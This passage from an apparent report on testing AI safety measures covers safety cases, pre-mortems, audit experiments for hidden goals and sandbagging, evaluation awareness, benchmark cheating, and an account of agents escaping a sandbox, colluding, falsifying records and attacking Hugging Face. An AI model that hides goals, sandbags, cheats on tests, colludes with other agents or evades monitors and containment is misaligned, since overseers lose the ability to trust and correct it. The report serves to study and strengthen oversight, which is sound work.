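Attackers can list possible defeaters for each step of a safety case. A defeater can show that a claim is false, that the evidence for it is unsound, or that the evidence is sound but does not support the claim. For the first sub-claim, attackers might discover that examiners missed half the planted goals in a later trial, or that somebody had told the examiners which models to suspect. They might also find that researchers had planted the goals by a crude method that leaves obvious traces. The examiners'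 success would then be real, but it would be weak evidence that they can find goals that arise naturally.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a real defeater for the fourth sub-claim. During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and restored limited access. The new tests may catch the same failures next time, but the case for the next model still needs a reason to believe that there are no other failures that the tests miss.

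The developer should have to answer each defeater with evidence or accept it as a remaining risk. Small doubts also add up. If each of the four sub-claims has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is only about 81%.

An argument that survives this process still gets only a 1 on the map's scale, since nobody has tested the measure. But a defeater that holds can lower a grade above 1. If the planted goals turn out to be unrealistically easy to find, graders should mark down every result that relied on them.

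### The pre-mortem

People who check a written argument tend to look for faults in what is written. The pre-mortem, popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, prompts them to look beyond the text. The organiser tells a group that the plan has failed and asks each person to write down why, alone, before anyone speaks. People who would hesitate to criticise a colleague's plan find it easier to explain a failure that has supposedly already happened.

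For the audit, the organiser might announce that it is October 2027 and that a model which passed its audit in March has sabotaged several banks' payment systems. The group might write:

- Staff had used the model for six weeks before the audit, and it had already altered the code that monitors it.
- The examiners had three weeks and ran out of time before they reached the model's internals.
- One examiner saw an odd result, but the lab persuaded her that the test was artificial.
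- The examiners used another of the lab's models to read the transcripts, and it missed the same things.
- The audit firm wanted another contract.

Most of these explanations concern people and schedules, which a technical safety case can easily leave out. Some have simple remedies, such as an audit date before any internal use. A pre-mortem doesn't show how likely each explanation is, and a vivid story can distract from a duller, more probable one.

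There is some evidence that a lab can act on a bad test result, contrary to the most pessimistic accounts. OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. But thezvi recounts that Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business because the model would not have been good for users. That reason would not apply to a model with a hidden goal that users never notice.

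### The reverse stress test

Banks usually test themselves by imagining a shock, such as a fall in house prices, and calculating their losses. In a reverse stress test, which British regulators have required since 2010, a bank starts from its own collapse and works back to what could cause it. This can reveal dangers that nobody had listed. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, failed in 2007 because it could no longer borrow enough from financial markets, even though most of its customers were still paying their mortgages.

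The attackers can start from the sabotaged payment systems in the same way and ask what would have to be true:

1. The model was able to get into the systems.
2. It did something there that its developers did not intend.
3. The audit missed the danger, or the lab ignored the result.
4. Monitoring after release missed it too, or reacted too slowly.
5. Nobody could stop the model or restore the systems in time.

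The breaches of 2026 suggest that the first condition already holds for some systems. The second can hold without a hidden goal, because a model could do the damage by persisting with a task and ignoring the limits on its authority, which is close to what OpenAI saw in GPT-6.1 Astra. Even a flawless audit could fail to prevent this if it looked only for hidden goals. The safety case should therefore either cover excessive persistence or name another measure that does.

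The third and fourth conditions are also more likely to occur together than they seem, because a model that keeps its plans out of its written reasoning could get past both the examiners and the monitors.

### Who should attack, and for what reward

Developers should attack their own safety cases, but they lose money if the attack succeeds. Assessors may also miss what a case leaves out. A Royal Air Force Nimrod exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, even though the aircraft type had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, proposed renaming such documents "risk cases" to focus people on what could fail.

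Clymer and colleagues want the developer to write a safety case and a competent group of outside experts to write a risk case against it. The two sides would exchange replies before a regulator decides. The proposal is modeled on the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration, where outside experts debate largely in public and take a formal vote. Clymer and colleagues also want regulators to fund the experts writing the risk case, so that at least as much expert effort goes into it as into the safety case.

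Testing a safety argument has been compared to putting the AI system on trial. The comparison describes the debate well but is a poor guide to the verdict, because a criminal court acquits when there is reasonable doubt, while a regulator should refuse approval until the developer has answered the serious objections.

The attackers should satisfy the same conflict-of-interest rules as the graders. A team might combine an audit specialist, a security researcher and someone who investigates accidents in another industry. Current and former lab staff can suggest defeaters as witnesses, since they often know where a measure is weakest. If two teams work separately, the overlap between their lists of defeaters gives an estimate of how many both missed, as it does for the map's searches.

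The organisers could pay attackers a fixed fee that covers the work, plus a bonus for each defeater that would change a grade. A flat fee alone gives attackers little reason to keep looking after the first week, while a bounty for every fault encourages them to submit trivial ones. Graders who don't know which attacker submitted a defeater should decide whether it would change a grade, after reading the developer's reply. The bonus should not depend on whether the measure passes overall, or attackers would gain by exaggerating.

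### The case for many lines of defence

No single measure is likely to survive all these attacks, so developers combine several. OpenAI uses defence in depth, so that if one safeguard fails, others limit the harm. It relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and system-level controls as a model gains wider access. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers and outside researchers are exploring ways to estimate the risk that remains with all the controls in place.

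The most detailed argument for combining audits with other measures is *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman. He compares safeguards to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. He proposes that a lab train a model as well as it can, then audit it several times using different methods. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, the lab looks for the cause, returns to an earlier stage of training and tries again. After release, monitoring serves as a second set of bumpers.

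Bowman does not expect anyone to understand alignment deeply before the first AGI systems arrive, but he argues that detecting misalignment is easier than preventing it. To get past half a dozen good "bumpers", or checks for misalignment, a model would have to keep its intentions out of both its internal representations and its written reasoning, and tell real opportunities to misbehave from many artificial ones. He thinks a model of roughly human ability could not do all of this at once.

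He acknowledges that with this approach labs largely give up on "highly-confident, principled arguments for safety". It would therefore be hard to justify a figure like 0.1% with a safety case built on bumpers. He also expects the approach to start failing once models are far better than people at reasoning about AI safety, so it is a plan for early AGI and not for ASI.

A lab that keeps retraining until a model passes may also end up selecting one that evades the tests. Suppose each round of training has a 50% chance of producing an aligned model, and the bumpers miss 1% of misaligned ones. The lab will need about two rounds on average, and the model that finally passes has a 1% chance of being misaligned. If each round has only a 5% chance of success, the lab will need about 17 rounds, and the chance that the passing model is misaligned rises to 16%, even though the bumpers are just as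 good. A lab should therefore publish how many versions failed before one passed.

Bowman wrote in 2025 that there had been essentially no natural cases of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. The failures OpenAI found in its long-running model weaken this claim but do not refute it, because better tests might have caught them.

He also proposes a good way to test all the bumpers together. A red team that knows every bumper tries to build a misaligned model that gets past them all. If the team succeeds, the bumpers are inadequate, but its failure would be only weak evidence of safety, since a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

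### Measures that fail under the same conditions

Bowman calls his lines of defence "largely-independent", and most of the benefit of having several depends on that independence. If six bumpers each missed 20% of misaligned models independently, about six in 100,000 of those models would get past all six. If they all missed the same 20%, the six together would still miss 20%.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven techniques for training or building aligned models to see whether they fail under the same conditions. Three adjust a model using feedback, which comes from people (RLHF), another AI that follows written principles (RLAIF), or a supervisor weaker than the model (weak-to-strong). In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and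 strengthens or suppresses them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and answers questions but has no goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and a stronger model learns from the result.

They check each technique against seven conditions:

- **Cost:** Developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the technique in money or lost performance.
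- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** Models start faking good behaviour early in training.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check one another cooperate instead.
- **Spillover:** Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in general. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.
- **Judging:** Checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
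- **Generalisation:** What a model learned in alignment training turns dangerous in new situations.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spillover | Judging | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | – | Fails | Fails | – | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| RLAIF | – | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Weak-to-strong | – | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
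| Debate | ? | Fails | – | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Representation engineering | – | – | Fails | – | – | – | Fails |
| Scientist AI | Fails | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification | Fails | – | – | – | – | – | Fails |

"Fails" means that the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition, a dash means that it is not prone to failing, and a question mark means that the answer is unclear.

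The three feedback techniques are inexpensive and fit easily into the way labs already train models, but they share five of the seven failure conditions. A lab that used all three would therefore have much less protection than it would get from three techniques that failed independently. Debate and representation engineering share only one condition, dangerous generalisation, which threatens six of the seven techniques. Dung and Mai recommend research on combining the two because they have so little overlap. When they wrote, nobody had shown debate working in a leading general model, so the combination is still a research proposal.

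The table records two researchers' judgements, which they describe as exploratory. In places they are more pessimistic in their text than in the table. In the text, they count extreme capability as a problem for Scientist AI, and deception and collusion as possible problems for iterated amplification. Two techniques that can fail under the same condition may still differ greatly in how often they do.

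Dung and Mai left out safety evaluations and monitoring, so their result does not directly contradict Bowman. They think such measures are promising additions because they work so differently from the ones they studied. But their method can also be applied to Bowman's bumpers. A model that recognises tests could defeat several kinds of behavioural test at once, though perhaps not a tool that reads its internals. Commercial pressure could defeat every bumper, because people have to decide whether each warning is serious enough to act on. Bowman accepts that these decisions will depend partly on what competitors are doing.

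### The arithmetic of a common cause

A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats several measures at once. Suppose an audit, a monitoring system and a sandbox each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose there is a 5% chance of a common cause that defeats all three measures, while each still fails 10% of the time overall. Without the common cause, each fails independently with probability *q*, where 0.05 + 0.95*q* = 0.10, so *q* is about 5.3%. The chance that all three fail is then 0.05 + 0.95*q*³, or about 5.0%. This is about fifty times the 0.1% chance if all failures were independent, although testing each measure by itself would show the same 10% failure rate in both cases.

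| Chance of a common cause | All three measures fail | With a fourth measure that also fails 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 5% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| 10% | 10.00% | 10.00% |

Adding a fourth measure makes the system ten times safer if the measures have no common cause of failure, but it barely helps if there is a 5% chance of a common cause that defeats all four. Halving that chance would roughly halve the risk.

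For AI, such numbers can only illustrate the problem. An engineer can estimate how often a pump fails from the records of thousands of pumps, but nobody has records of thousands of AGI systems with and without audits. The failure rates also aren't fixed, because a model with a hidden goal, or a person misusing a model, may search for the one approach that gets past every layer. The rates will change with each new model too, and a jump in capability could weaken several measures at once. A developer who multiplies three failure rates and announces a 0.1% risk has assumed that the measures fail independently, and the attackers should ask for evidence of that.

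Each entry in the map could have a "defeated by" field that uses the same wording for the same condition throughout. An audit's entry would include "model recognises tests" and "lab under pressure to release". A regulator considering an audit and a monitoring system together could then compare the two entries to see which conditions would defeat both.

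## Testing measures by experiment

The safety case for an alignment audit rests on a claim that researchers can test on today's models: examiners would find a hidden goal if there were one. A fair test of this or any other safety measure has six parts:

1. The testers write down the claim and the rule for success before they start, so they can't decide later that a near miss counts.
2. The people who judge the result gain nothing from a pass.
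3. The testers plant a known fault for the examiners to find.
4. An adversary designs the fault to get past the examiners and adapts as they improve.
5. The examiners also receive models without the fault, so that false alarms count against them, and don't know which are which.
6. The testers publish the result whatever it is.

An experiment in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) has nearly all of these. The team came from the British government's AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, so it was not fully independent of the labs. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which performed below their ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The red team could use the password to prove that the ability was still there. The other three models did their best, but the red team gave them odd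 habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the examiners.

To win, the examiners had to give each sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each innocent model at most 50%, with evidence that a referee found clear. In 160 person-hours of reading answers, trying prompts and studying the models' internals, they classified one model out of five correctly. They missed a sandbagger and accused all three innocent models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they found the sandbagger they had missed but still got only two of the five right, compared with an average of 2.5 from tossing a coin for each model.

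The experiment also showed that training a sandbagger on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it is a poor way to identify sandbaggers. But a lab that only wants to know what its models can do could train every model this way before testing it, which Taylor and colleagues recommend as a short-term precaution.

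They caution that their red team trained the models directly to underperform, whereas a model that sandbagged for its own reasons might reveal this in its written reasoning, or might adapt and be harder to catch. The experiment also had only one team of examiners and ten models, including five from a practice game, which is too few to estimate a detection rate.

### Searches for a planted goal

In the best-known audit experiment, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. It learned from invented documents, for example, that the system rewards film recommendations and unnecessary decimal places. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues,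 *AuditBench*, 2026). The team that failed could only query the model, while the others could also study its internals and training data. No team was given a model without a hidden goal, so the experiment did not measure false alarms.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start fresh as often as researchers like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent solved the same game 13% of the time, and many agents working in parallel with pooled findings solved it 42%of the time. These figures may be too high, because Anthropic also used the game to develop the agents. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were essential to winning.

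Some of the methods did not work on a second model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same goal in an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B. Two indirect ways of questioning had made the original model reveal relevant information in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. On the Llama model, both rates were close to zero. Its training differed from the original's, so an audit's success may depend on the method used to plant the goal as well as on the examiners' skill.

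*AuditBench* tests this directly. Its 56 models cover 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and scepticism about AI regulation. Each behaviour was planted in two ways, with two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI investigator, running on one of Anthropic's smaller models, questions each model and makes ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which has another model write many varied prompts, raised that to 58%.

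The average across tools was 51.3% for the group of models that was easiest to audit and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest group, the investigator did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with chat alone, because an unreliable tool can send it after false leads. Tools that read a model's internals helped on some easy models but did harm on difficult ones, although they succeeded in the game by Marks and colleagues. A map should therefore not assume that deeper access always improves an audit. *AuditBench* has no innocent models either, and with ten guesses the investigator could easily name a common trait such as flattery by luck.

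*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the running example. Anthropic tested a light version of the audit it runs before releasing a model. It trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's own work, for instance by deleting data, and added two innocent versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who reviews the results of Anthropic's real audits, reviewed these results too and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

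The automated auditor alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but lost that evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of transcripts. A lab that relies on the summary to save time could therefore release a saboteur despite having clear evidence against it in the transcripts.

This was also an easy test because the saboteurs were "overt", as the title puts it. Nobody had trained them to hide, and one wrote about its hidden goal in its reasoning. In one respect the test was harder than a real audit, because even the innocent versions behaved worse than the commercial Claude models. Three models is also a very small sample. An audit that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about one time in 20.

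### Auditing research that a model may have sabotaged

Labs increasingly use AI to do safety research, so a misaligned model could corrupt the experiments meant to detect it. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether auditors would notice such sabotage. A human expert, standing in for the model, carried out 10 new research projects honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions designed to change the main conclusion. Twenty-five auditors did 104 audits. For each audit, they had 90 minutes of working time, the full record of the project, help from AI and as much computing as they wanted.

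The auditors did little better than guessing. In a randomly chosen pair of audits, one of a sabotaged project and one of an honest project, the sabotaged project had the higher suspicion score 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The margin of error runs from 37% to 77%. Auditors fully identified an act of sabotage in 17% of the cases where they could have, and for 16 of the 33 acts, no auditor made even a partial identification.

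False alarms would make such audits almost useless where sabotage is rare. At one threshold, the auditors flagged 51% of the sabotaged projects and 31% of the honest ones. If 100 of 10,000 projects were sabotaged, the auditors would flag 51 of those and 3,069 honest ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged projects would be sabotaged.

The best AI auditors probably did better than the human auditors, even though the AIs couldn't run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 73% on the comparison of pairs and fully identified 32% of the acts of sabotage, but with so few projects, its lead over people could be chance. Combining reports helped more reliably. When a partial diagnosis earned half marks, one human audit scored 22% on average, and the best findings from two audits scored 34%. The 34% assumes that somebody can tell correct diagnoses from wrong ones, which nobody has yet shown.

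One person did all the sabotage and already knew the honest results, an advantage a real model might not have. The study tests a different measure from the alignment audit, so it should have its own entry on the map. It is still relevant to the audit entry because Anthropic's audits already rely on AI to produce and summarise the transcripts.

### The grades after these experiments

The audit entry had a provisional grade of 2 for today's models, pending experiments of this kind. They support different claims to different degrees.

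| Claim about today's models | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An audit catches a saboteur that does not hide | 3 | A blind test included innocent models, but Anthropic was testing its own audit |
| An audit finds a planted goal that the model hides | 2 | Three of four teams succeeded, but nobody measured false alarms |
| An audit identifies sandbagging models | 1 | Examiners did worse than chance in a controlled test |
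| Training on one correct answer removes planted sandbagging | 3 | It worked on every sandbagger, but the team included a lab employee |
| Varied prompts from another model help an AI investigator | 3 | *AuditBench* compared tools on the same models, but several authors work for Anthropic |

The entry's threat model is an AI that behaves well in tests, so the relevant claim is the one about hidden goals. A failed test can be excellent evidence, but only that the measure doesn't work. The grade stays at 2, and the graders can remove the word "provisional". They should also add the failure to identify sandbaggers to the entry's known failures.

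### When the model recognises the test

In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of whether training can stop models from acting covertly, for example by secretly breaking rules or doing badly on purpose. They taught models to reason about written principles against such behaviour, then tested them on 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the researchers also found that models act covertly less often when they believe they are being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear outside testing. During one training run, o3's remarks about being tested rose tenfold, which suggests that the problem can grow as training continues.

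Evaluation awareness makes a pass much less informative. Under the safety case's assumptions, 5% of models have a hidden goal and examiners catch 90% of those, so about 0.5% of the models that pass have one. But suppose four in five of the models with hidden goals recognise the audit, and examiners catch only 10% of these and 90% of the rest. They then catch 13 of the 50 models with hidden goals in every 1,000, or 26%. The other 37 pass along with the 950 models that have no hidden goal, so 3.7% of the models that pass have one, only slightly below the original 5%.

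Discarding the runs in which a model says it recognises the test won't work if models recognise tests without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared what six open-weight models represent internally with what they write. In every model, at least one layer distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to 1,000 test prompts contained no sign that it recognised the test, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would contain one. When the researchers pushed models towards the internal pattern for "test", the models mentioned tests more often, so the pattern has some influence on what they write.

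It can even be a bad sign when a model doesn't mention that it is being tested. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) calls evaluation awareness a "standing confounder" in tests for scheming. On an outside benchmark, its deliberately misaligned model showed awareness in at most 1% of episodes, compared with 6% to 23% for ordinary models. A tester who relied on written remarks would have trusted the misaligned model's results more.

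When a model often recognises that it is being tested, the right response may be to give no verdict. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. A map should record this as "no result", separate from a pass or a lab's refusal to allow the test. If testers report a pass, graders should lower the claim by one step unless the testers show that the model did not recognise the test, or that recognising it made no difference. The Oxford rules allow this because a test that the model recognises does not match the question of how it behaves in use.

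### One set of results, three scores

The scoring rule can matter as much as the test. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the number of hours a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested the same way. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task.

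| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. A law requiring extra safeguards above 24 hours would exempt the model under METR's standard rule but cover it under either alternative.

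Each rule can be defended. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure is reasonable because the model has not shown that it can do the task honestly. But the model might have solved the task if cheating had been impossible, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so it was not neutral. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and relied on other benchmark scores and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

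Because METR had a standard rule, nobody could choose the most convenient figure afterwards. Publishing the other two figures let readers see how little the first one meant. Organisers of a map should require both a rule set in advance and publication of the alternative figures. For an audit, the rule should specify whether a model fails if it shows an unintended goal once in 1,000 conversations, and whether a vague suspicion counts as finding the goal.

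The claim that GPT-5.6 Sol has a horizon of 11.3 hours should stay at 2, since METR doesn't endorse the number. The terms of METR's work would also keep the claim below 4, because METR was under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says that this changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information.

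METR found the model's misbehaviour partly reassuring because OpenAI had caught and reported it, which suggested that the company would also notice something worse, such as a model seeking power. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because it might have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning has some merit, but less than two weeks later a large group of OpenAI's agents, some of them running on GPT-5.6 Sol, spent days doing things nobody had authorised.

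### The Hugging Face attack as a test of containment

The attack on Hugging Face unintentionally tested a safety measure. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the benchmark's target programs are impossible to exploit in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another.

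METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been more interested in learning how the benchmark scored them than in stealing answers. They divided up the work, and some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the group. Some also learned to falsify parts of their own records. This happened in at least 7% of the transcripts, and as far as METR could tell, every case was a small test.

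One documented escape refutes the claim that this setup kept agents isolated, however good the earlier evidence was. The entry on sandboxes should list the attack as a known failure, and graders should lower the score of any claim about isolating many capable agents to 1 until somebody tests a repaired design. The attack does not show how often sandboxes fail, because there was no comparison group. It also complicates the usual worry about evaluation awareness, because the agents knew they were being scored, recognised that the attack was outside their task, and took part anyway.

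The investigation also tested what outsiders can learn. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI, spent six days at OpenAI. They first received about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them a much broader set, and they ended up with about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, along with the messages. They also questioned nine researchers in some depth.

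The investigators checked the records using a method that others could copy. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the main message board. Without such a check, a company could hand over a thousand harmless transcripts and leave out the important ones without anyone noticing.

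Much remained out of reach:

- OpenAI set the dates, which excluded earlier incidents in training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.
- The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or whether OpenAI's planned repairs would help.
- The investigators could not question the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI had since shut off.
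- They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data.
- They could not rule out that some agents had falsified records too well for anyone to notice.

Most transcripts were also far too long to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that it had lied.

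OpenAI did not pay for the work. METR says the report notes every OpenAI redaction that was important to METR's conclusions. It also admits that, while drafting, it considered that a harsh experience might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, which is a good reason not to treat the report as fully independent confirmation. METR had acknowledged that a full investigation, including root causes and proposed remedies, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

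### What outsiders can test, and at what cost

People testing measures for a map will rarely get six days inside a lab, but much of the research on audits did not need that access because it used models that anyone can download.

| Access | What outsiders can do | What they cannot test | Example and reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Study internals, retrain the model, plant faults, publish freely | Closed frontier models; a lab's procedures | Taylor and colleagues: 240 person-hours for the examiners in the final game |
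| Public interface | Question the model, rerun published tests, compare companies | Internals, training data, models used only inside the lab | Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models; no total given |
| Special interface | Read the model's full reasoning; test it without some safeguards | Training; internal use, beyond what the lab reports | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol; no total given |
| Inside the lab | Read internal transcripts, question staff | Whatever the lab puts out of scope | METR on the Hugging Face attack: six days and about $400,000 in free computing |

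At an assumed $150 an hour, 240 person-hours would cost $36,000, plus computing and the red team's time. That is about a tenth of what the investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent on computing alone, and far below the $300,000 or more that Brundage and colleagues estimate for their most limited company audit. So open-weight models are the cheapest place to find out whether a method works at all. But a result on Llama 3.3 70B is evidence about similar models, and graders should lower the grade if a lab cites it as evidence about a much more capable one.

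A public interface is good for checking a lab's published figures. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tried an unusual version of this, in which each company ran its internal alignment tests on the other's models. Anthropic reports that OpenAI's results taught it about limitations in its own models. Competitors have the necessary skill and little reason to flatter one another, but they might gain from judging each other harshly or from tacitly agreeing to be gentle. Their results should count as lab evidence, with a grade of 3 at most.

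Inside access is worth its drawbacks for questions about a lab's own conduct, such as whether it monitors every agent, and for one experiment that none of these studies carried out. A lab could give an outside red team a copy of its newest model and have them plant a goal in it. The lab could then pass that copy, mixed with untouched ones, to a separate outside team of auditors. If neither team took the lab's money and the lab could not block publication, a success would give the audit entry its first 4.

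## Testing whether a measure would hold for superintelligence

Even a 4 for the alignment audit would apply only to models like those in the experiment. Nobody can plant a goal in an ASI and test whether examiners find it, because no ASI exists. Results from weaker models may not carry over, because nearly all of them depend on people being able to recognise bad behaviour. People can tell that something is wrong when a model deletes a company's data, but if an ASI redesigned a power grid's software, an examiner might read every line and still not know whether the change was harmful.

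How badly this affects a measure depends on what the measure needs.

| What the measure needs | Example | Why it could fail for ASI | Nearest available test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who understand the AI's work | Engineers who read an AI's code before it runs | The work is too complex, or the AI is too persuasive | Non-experts supervise work that experts can mark |
| A weaker AI that people trust | An AI monitor that watches a stronger model | The stronger AI fools the weaker one, or both have the same fault | Weak models supervise stronger ones |
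| A proof | A mathematical guarantee that a system stays within set limits | The real system does not match the proof's assumptions | Attackers try to break the assumptions on existing systems |
| No ASI | An agreement not to build one | Somebody builds one anyway | People play rival labs and states |

A measure can move between these groups. People once did most of the work in an alignment audit, but AI now does much of it, so an audit needs a trustworthy AI as well as competent people.

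A proof would hold however clever the system was, but only for properties that somebody has defined mathematically. Nobody has defined "hidden goal" precisely enough to prove that a model lacks one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that some theoretical approaches could give stronger guarantees but says it is unclear whether they will be ready in time. Most of the research therefore concerns weaker AI systems that supervise stronger ones.

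### Weak teachers and strong students

Researchers can imitate the problem by letting a weak model stand in for people and a stronger model stand in for the ASI. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). It has four steps:

1. Train a weak model on correct answers and measure its accuracy, *w*.
2. Have the weak model label new questions, mistakes included.
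3. Train a strong model on those labels and measure its accuracy, *s*.
4. Train another copy of the strong model on correct answers to find out what it could have achieved, *c*.

The "performance gap recovered" is (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*), where *w* is the weak model's accuracy, *s* is the strong model's accuracy when trained on the weak model's labels, and *c* is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If these are 60%, 84% and 90%, the strong model has recovered 24 of the 30 points in that gap, or 80%. A score of 0% would mean that the strong model was no better than the weak one.

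In the original experiments, GPT-4 was trained on labels from a teacher model at roughly the level of GPT-2, with an extra incentive to trust its own confident answers. It did much better than its teacher and came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The researchers think this is because a strong model already has a good grasp of many tasks, so the labels only need to show it which one to do. A good student should therefore disagree with its teacher when the teacher is wrong.

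*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on this effect. The teacher has to perform well on new cases and be well calibrated, and too much training on its labels makes the student learn the teacher's mistakes. People supervising an ASI might not perform well enough on new cases, because they could be wrong about most of the questions that matter.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an attempt to have Claude improve weak-to-strong training. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026), an article on a cryptocurrency news site, reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% of the gap in five days, while human researchers recovered 23% in seven. Even a 97% recovery would be little evidence about ASI, because the formula requires *c*, which nobody can measure without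 the correct answers. If people had correct answers to the questions they wanted an ASI to solve, they would not need a weak teacher.

### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how often a weaker AI would succeed in overseeing a stronger one. They work at MIT, so their evidence does not come from a lab. (One of them, Max Tegmark, co-founded the Future of Life Institute.)

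"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" treats oversight as a game between a "Guard" that oversees and a "Houdini" that tries to get past it. Each model gets one rating for each role, on the Elo scale used in chess. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)). Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points below the Houdini wins about 9% of the time.

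They then compare these ratings with each AI's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. In their model, skill at a game stays flat until an AI is capable enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and flattens once the AI can't play any better.

The table shows their estimates for a target AI with a general rating 400 points above the first overseer's. They allowed for several rounds of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next.

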